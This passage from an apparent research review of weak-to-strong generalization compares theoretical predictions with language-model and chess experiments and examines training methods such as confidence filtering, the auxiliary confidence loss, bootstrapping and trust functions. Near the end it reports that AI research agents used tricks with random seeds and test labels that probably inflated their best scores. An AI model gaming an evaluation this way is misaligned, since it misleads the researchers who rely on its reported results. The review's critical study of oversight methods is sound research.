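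Moniri and Hassani show that a student can still beat a supervisor that uses the same features and the best ordinary penalty. The student needs a penalty that weighs some features more heavily than others and suits the task better, which they suggest could come from better pretraining.

The student may not need even that advantage. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give both models the same features and the same training rule, with no penalty and no early stopping. The student still beats its supervisor for an intermediate number of weak labels. With fewer labels than features, it can't reproduce everything the supervisor learned. It loses the signal if there are too few labels and picks up the noise if there are too many. The useful range of label counts depends on the noise and on how quickly the features' variances fall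 off, and it can split in two. Dong and colleagues find no such improvement for identical features because they assume there are enough labels to cover every dimension the features occupy.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* similarly finds that a student can improve on an identical supervisor by filtering out noise from the supervisor's training. A supervisor about as strong as the student can therefore help, but how much depends on where the remaining errors come from and how many weak labels the student is trained on.

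### Comparison with language models

In experiments from 2023, performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with supervisor size on both language tasks and chess, as the square law predicts. But the law also predicts a PGR close to 1 when the supervisor's error is small, and Medvedev and colleagues point out that PGR on the language tasks fluctuated between about 0.20 and 0.80.

The Qwen-14B experiments allow a rough numerical check. In the table, L is the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the strong ceiling, divided by the gap between chance and the ceiling. This treats accuracy as if it were squared error, so only large differences are meaningful.

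| Task | Supervisor | L | PGR under the square law | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| | Qwen-1.8B | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| | Qwen-1.8B | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| | Qwen-1.8B | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.21 |

The law predicts that PGR will rise by at least 0.30 on every task, but it rose by 0.14 on BoolQ and hardly changed on SciQ and CosmosQA. A constant-factor improvement fits the SciQ and CosmosQA results better. Whichever supervisor the student had, its distance from the ceiling was about 55% of the supervisor's on SciQ and 79% on CosmosQA.

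Oliveira and Paquette would expect a constant factor between the student's error and the supervisor's if the supervisors couldn't represent part of the task, and Dong and colleagues would expect one if the stronger supervisor only had less noise. Comparing two supervisors from different model families can't show which explanation is right. Yao and colleagues found that student accuracy rose under larger supervisors, but most of these theories predict that, so it doesn't distinguish between the explanations either.

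### Where the assumptions fail

The square-law student is not pretrained, so it learns everything from the labels. A pretrained language model, however, may already do well on the task. Moniri and Hassani analyse a case closer to this one, in which the answer combines an easy part specific to the task with a hard part common to many tasks. The student can learn only the easy part from the supervisor and retains the hard part from pretraining. A better supervisor would then reduce only some of the student's error, and the rest would depend on pretraining.

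Most of these theories also keep the models' features fixed. Dong and colleagues defend this by citing evidence that a large model behaves approximately like a linear model during finetuning. Moniri and Hassani accept the approximation for part of their analysis, but note that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains when finetuning could change the features. The student that Oh and colleagues study learns new features, and it also gets worse with overtraining when labels are abundant. The finding that overtraining hurts the student may therefore apply to language models better than any particular exponent does.

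The best stopping time in the square law depends on the degree of the correct answer, which a developer wouldn't know. Some of the rise in PGR measured in 2023 could therefore come from training too long under poor supervisors rather than from the square law.

A law that predicts the student's error from L alone also needs supervisors whose errors change in a regular way as they improve. Random feature networks meet this condition because a supervisor's width determines which patterns it gets wrong. Without this regularity, Li and Cai show that supervisors with equal errors can have very different students, so students supervised by GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B need not lie on a single curve.

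## Which training methods help at which supervisor strength

Each training method works against particular kinds of error, so seeing where it helps gives indirect evidence of which kind a student faces, which accuracy figures don't show directly. If a method helps only under weak supervisors, the errors it removes probably do the most harm there.

| Method | Errors it can reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
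| Confidence filtering | Those on labels the supervisor is unsure of | Fewer training examples, and easier ones |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | Those that contradict the student's own answer | The student's own mistakes become harder to correct |
| Bootstrapping | Those that arise when the gap is wide | More models to train, and usually more data |
| Trust functions | Those that leave a trace in the supervisor's internal activations | Correct labels from a similar task |

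### Keeping only the most confident labels

In confidence filtering, the student trains only on the labels the supervisor is surest of, which in these experiments were the top 5% to 20% of examples in each class. This can work only if confident labels are more often right, and Burns and colleagues found that the weak labels were typically well calibrated. On both language tasks and chess, filtering helped when the labels were about 60% accurate and stopped helping at about 70% to 80%. These experiments were preliminary and not carefully tuned.

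The loss of data could explain most of this pattern. By the earlier formula for random flips, a filter that keeps a share k of the labels and raises their accuracy from p to a increases their total worth in correct labels only when

k(2a − 1)² > (2p − 1)²

The table gives the accuracy that the remaining labels must exceed.

| Accuracy of all labels | Keeping 5% | Keeping 10% | Keeping 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
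| 60% | 94.7% | 81.6% | 72.4% |
| 65% | impossible | 97.4% | 83.5% |
| 70% | impossible | impossible | 94.7% |
| 75% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

If the supervisor is 75% accurate, even perfect labels couldn't make up for losing four fifths of the data. The calculated cut-off is close to the one in the experiments, although real errors aren't random and chess isn't a yes-or-no task. The calculation matters less if the student has more labels than it needs.

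Filtering also tends to leave the student with easier questions, since supervisors are usually surest about those. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of correctly labelled language examples and varied only the maximum difficulty. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder examples. Filtering a good supervisor's labels removes few errors and may leave a less useful set of questions. Shi and colleagues try to avoid losing harder questions by training the student on the labels the supervisor gives most consistently, then having the student label the discarded questions and filtering its answers in the same way.

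The language result is harder to explain by random noise alone, because soft labels already give less weight to doubtful answers. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labels are 90% accurate and the rest are 56.7% accurate, for an average of 60%. All 1,000 labels are worth 40 correct labels if counted equally and 80 if weighted by confidence, while the best 100 are worth 64. If the low-confidence errors were random, a student that averaged calibrated soft labels would therefore do worse when the low-confidence labels were filtered out. Since filtering helped, those errors may have followed patterns that the student learned. This inference is tentative because finetuning a language model is not simple averaging.

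### Mixing in the student's own answers

The auxiliary confidence loss, the "confidence term" of earlier sections, changes the target that the student trains towards:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's hardened prediction

The hardened prediction is 1 if the student's probability of "yes" is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half the predictions in each batch were above it, which assumes the classes are balanced. Over the first fifth of training, they raised α from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

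Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, the student gives it 0.80, the threshold is 0.5 and α is 0.5. The student's 0.80 is above the threshold, so it counts as 1, and the target is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Training on this target lowers the student's confidence but keeps its answer at "yes", whereas plain finetuning would pull it towards 0.30 and a "no".

Once α reaches 0.5, no single weak label can move the target to the other side of 0.5, however confident the supervisor is, so the supervisor can overrule the student's individual answers mainly during the warm-up. After that, the loss mostly preserves the answers the student already has, so it makes sense that it reduces overfitting to the supervisor's mistakes. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) used a lower α of 0.2, at which a weak label below 0.375 can still overrule a student's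 "yes". The loss improved its students slightly.

Whether this protection helps depends on who is right when student and supervisor disagree. On a yes-or-no task, exactly one of them is. If they disagree on a share D of questions, the student is right in a fraction

1/2 + (S − W)/(2D)

of those cases, where S and W are the accuracies of student and supervisor. For a student at 78% and a supervisor at 60% that disagree on 30% of questions, the fraction is 80%. For a student at 89% and a supervisor at 88% that disagree on 10%, it is only 55%, so reinforcing the student's answers protects almost as many mistakes as it prevents.

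The 2023 results fit this account. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80. With smaller students it did slightly worse than plain finetuning, and on some datasets it hurt when the gap between supervisor and student was small. The loss helps when plain finetuning would teach the student to replace its own better answer with the supervisor's, so its success at large gaps is evidence that the supervisor's learnable errors cause much of the lost performance there.

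That comparison varied the student as well as the supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* kept the student fixed, using Qwen-14B, and tested the loss with two supervisors. The last column shows results for the paper's own method.

| Task | Supervisor | Supervisor accuracy (%) | Plain finetuning (%) | Confidence loss (%) | Selective method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.70 | 77.90 | 82.20 | 83.30 |
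| | Qwen-1.8B | 83.80 | 88.10 | 89.50 | 90.60 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.91 | 65.89 | 62.22 | 68.64 |
| | Qwen-1.8B | 78.92 | 80.85 | 82.53 | 83.39 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.17 | 71.99 | 73.37 | 75.11 |
| | Qwen-1.8B | 79.13 | 81.37 | 81.34 | 83.85 |

On SciQ and CosmosQA, the loss helped more under the weaker supervisor. On BoolQ, it helped under Qwen-1.8B but made GPT-2's student less accurate than GPT-2 itself. After plain finetuning, that student was only one point more accurate than GPT-2, so when the two disagreed, the student was right little more than half the time. Even under a weak supervisor, the loss works only if the student's own answers are clearly better than the supervisor's.

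The selective method makes this condition explicit. A classifier estimates the probability that the student knows the answer to each question. If the probability is above 0.8, the student's own answer replaces the weak label. Otherwise, the method adjusts the weak label towards the weak labels of similar questions. The method outperformed plain finetuning in all six cases, by 2.8 to 5.4 points under GPT-2 supervision and about 2.5 points under Qwen-1.8B supervision. However, training the classifier requires correct labels from other datasets.

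EleutherAI found a weaker effect with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but two statistical tests of the size of the improvement gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. If the loss were equally likely to help or hurt on each dataset, it would win on 16 or more only about 1% of the time, so the drops on the few datasets where it did worse must have been large compared with the typical gain. EleutherAI also points out that the 2023 effect was small for models of roughly this size. The result is compatible with the original one, but it is weak evidence for using the loss on small open models.

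### Replacing one large gap with several small ones

In bootstrapping, a weak supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which then labels data for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate model sizes. On chess, students trained directly by a much weaker supervisor stopped improving as they got larger, but bootstrapped students continued to improve. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

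They attribute the difference to how PGR changed with the gap. On chess, PGR was high for small gaps and low for large ones, so several small steps could recover more than one large step. On the other two tasks, PGR stayed roughly constant or rose as the gap widened, so there was less to gain from taking small steps.

The next table illustrates this with a supervisor at 60% and three successive students with ceilings of 70%, 80% and 90%. All the figures are invented.

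| How PGR changes with the gap | PGR of each small step | PGR of one large step | Final student after three steps (%) | Final student after one step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls, as on chess | 0.5 | 0.1 | 81.3 | 63.0 |
| Rises, as on language tasks | 0.3 | 0.5 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| Low throughout, as in reward modeling | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6 | 63.0 |

In the last row, bootstrapping still adds 2.6 points, because the final student learns from a somewhat better supervisor. The reward modeling experiments showed no such improvement. One possible reason is that the intermediate models learned some of the first supervisor's mistakes and repeated them consistently enough for the next model to learn them too, so the extra steps didn't remove them.

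Bootstrapping results may also depend on whether each model labels new data or the data it was finetuned on. For chess, Burns and colleagues used a new set of 50,000 puzzles at each step. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), which uses bootstrapping as a baseline, has the intermediate model relabel the data it was finetuned on. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, students repeated more of the supervisor's errors on their training examples than on new ones, so relabelling the same data probably preserves more mistakes than labelling new data would.

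Using a trained student to relabel its training data, then training a new student of the same size on those labels, doesn't seem to help. EleutherAI tried two rounds of this, each with a fresh copy of the same model, and neither round consistently improved on the first student.

In a newer chess experiment, *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) found smaller benefits from plain bootstrapping, using a chain of Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Compared with direct training by the smallest model, the chain raised accuracy from 27.0% to 30.1% for the 4-billion-parameter student, from 33.7% to 34.2% for the 8-billion-parameter student and from 38.1% to 39.1% for the 14-billion-parameter student. The largest student scored only 40.0% when trained on the same number of correct labels, so the chain had little room to improve on direct training.

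### Learning when to believe the supervisor

A trust function is a small neural network that takes the supervisor's internal activations at the last token of its answer and estimates the probability that the weak label is correct. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train this network on a dataset with correct labels, apply it to new questions, and train the student only on the weak labels it scores highest. This is confidence filtering with a learned estimate in place of the supervisor's own probabilities.

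On five multiple-choice tests, a Qwen3 supervisor with 0.6 billion parameters was 52.6% accurate, but 98% of the labels that the filter kept were correct. A 14-billion-parameter student trained on those labels reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 86.0% when trained on unfiltered weak labels and 87.0% when trained on correct labels. The student scored 79.4% before training, so unfiltered labels produced most of the improvement that correct labels did.

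Unlike most work on training methods, the study varied supervisor strength for a fixed student. It trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, using weak labels for one set of problems, and tested it on a different set from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | 1.7B supervisor, 4.3% accurate | 4B supervisor, 10.9% accurate | 8B supervisor, 18.9% accurate |
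|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Unfiltered weak labels | 26.0% | 27.2% | 26.8% |
| Labels with high supervisor confidence | 25.6% | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| Labels with high trust scores | 26.6% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| Correct labels | 27.4% | 28.7% | 28.4% |

Trust filtering beat unfiltered labels by 0.6 to 0.7 points under every supervisor, so its benefit didn't depend on supervisor strength in this range. Filtering by the supervisor's own confidence was no better than no filtering under the two weaker supervisors and 0.5 points better under the strongest. These differences are smaller than the 1.3-point variation in the bottom row, where the student and label type stay the same.

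The supervisor itself seems to have made little difference. Its accuracy more than quadrupled from left to right, but the student trained on unfiltered labels improved by less than a point, and the student's PGR fell from 0.94 to 0.83. The same pattern would appear if the labels had no effect on what the student learned, and Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when trained with random rewards.

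Another explanation is that the supervisors were better at the training problems than at AIME. For each of the three supervisors, 68% to 73% of the labels that the trust function kept were correct, so the weakest supervisor's kept labels were about as accurate as the others'.

To address the concern about random rewards, Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B as the student and Gemma 3 1B (43.5% accurate on MATH-500) as the supervisor. Unfiltered labels lowered the student's accuracy from 45.8% to 43.0%. Trust-filtered labels raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached with correct labels. This is better evidence that wrong labels harm the student and that the filter removes them, but it covers only one supervisor.

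On chess, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 44.1% when trained on trust-filtered labels from the 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor and 46.1% when the supervisor had 8 billion parameters. A chain that applied the filter at every step reached 48.2%. All three scores were higher than the student's score when trained on correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles, so the filter must do more than remove errors.

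When the researchers corrected the 4.7% of the smallest supervisor's filtered labels that the dataset marks as wrong, the student's accuracy fell from 44.1% to 43.6%. A chess engine confirmed that some of these "wrong" moves were good alternatives, but most of the filter's benefit came from which puzzles it selected.

The filter kept easier puzzles more often, but that doesn't explain the benefit for large students. A random sample with the same mix of difficulties raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student from 22.1% to 24.8% but lowered the 14-billion-parameter one from 38.1% to 35.9%. The chess results therefore provide little evidence about which supervisor errors are hardest for a student to correct.

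They are also hard to place on a scale of supervisor strength. The smallest supervisor's published accuracy on chess is 6.9%. If its labels were right that rarely, giving every label a 6.9% chance of being right would produce an average squared error of 0.064. The trust function was informative and well calibrated, so its error should have been lower than that. It was 0.113, so the labels used to test it must have been right more than 6.9% of the time.

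Trust functions need correct labels, which limits their use for questions that people can't answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a chess trust function scored 0.76 with 100 labelled examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000, but a developer with 50,000 correct labels could train the student on them directly. A trust function can transfer between datasets with the same format, such as two sets of multiple-choice questions, but when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved one from chess to multiple-choice questions, it scored only 0.56.

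A developer who is only choosing between supervisors may need fewer correct labels. Li and Cai show that, for linear students, the number of labels needed to choose weights for m supervisors depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however many features the student has.

### Methods found by AI agents

Wen and colleagues started nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, each on a different research direction. The agents searched for methods on the chat-reply task, with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor and the 4-billion-parameter student. After five days, 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000, their best method had a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best hand-tuned method.

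The next table describes five of the agents' other methods.

| Method | What it does with the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search | Favours labels that agree with a direction found in the student's features without labels, then tunes the student to give consistent answers when the replies swap places | 0.93 |
| Posterior labels | Estimates the supervisor's reliability on each example and combines its label with the untrained student's preference | 0.78 |
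| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the labels that best fit the student's features | 0.75 |
| Confident labels first | Trains on the supervisor's most confident half, then on everything at a lower learning rate | 0.68 |
| Learnability smoothing | Replaces weak labels with the student's predictions for held-out examples, and softens those it finds hard to learn | 0.62 |

Four of the five use the student's features or predictions to estimate which labels are correct, much as the confidence loss does. Their success suggests that many of this supervisor's errors contradicted something the student already represented. The other method, fourth in the table, uses only the supervisor's confidence. Unlike a simple filter, it eventually trains on every example, so it doesn't lose data or hard questions. The researchers also hand-tuned plain training on confident labels, which scored no higher than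 0.23.

Overlap density removes labels that the student's features can't predict, so it should remove random errors and keep systematic ones. EleutherAI tried a similar idea, dropping the 10% of labels that most strongly disagreed with a simple classifier on the student's features, and got worse results than with no filtering. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and overlap density combines several signals, so the results don't show whether random errors are the main problem under a supervisor of this size.

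The agents' tricks with random seeds and test labels probably inflated the highest PGRs, but the best method also worked on mathematics and code after the researchers adjusted its settings. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the untrained student's predictions were much weaker. Posterior labels brought no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. The researchers thought the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Like the confidence loss on BoolQ, these methods fail when the student has no good answer of its own.

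Because Wen and colleagues used only one supervisor, and describe its accuracy only as better than random, we can't tell whether the same methods would perform best with a near-chance or near-peer supervisor. They have released the code and datasets, so the five methods could be rerun with the same student and a range of supervisors.
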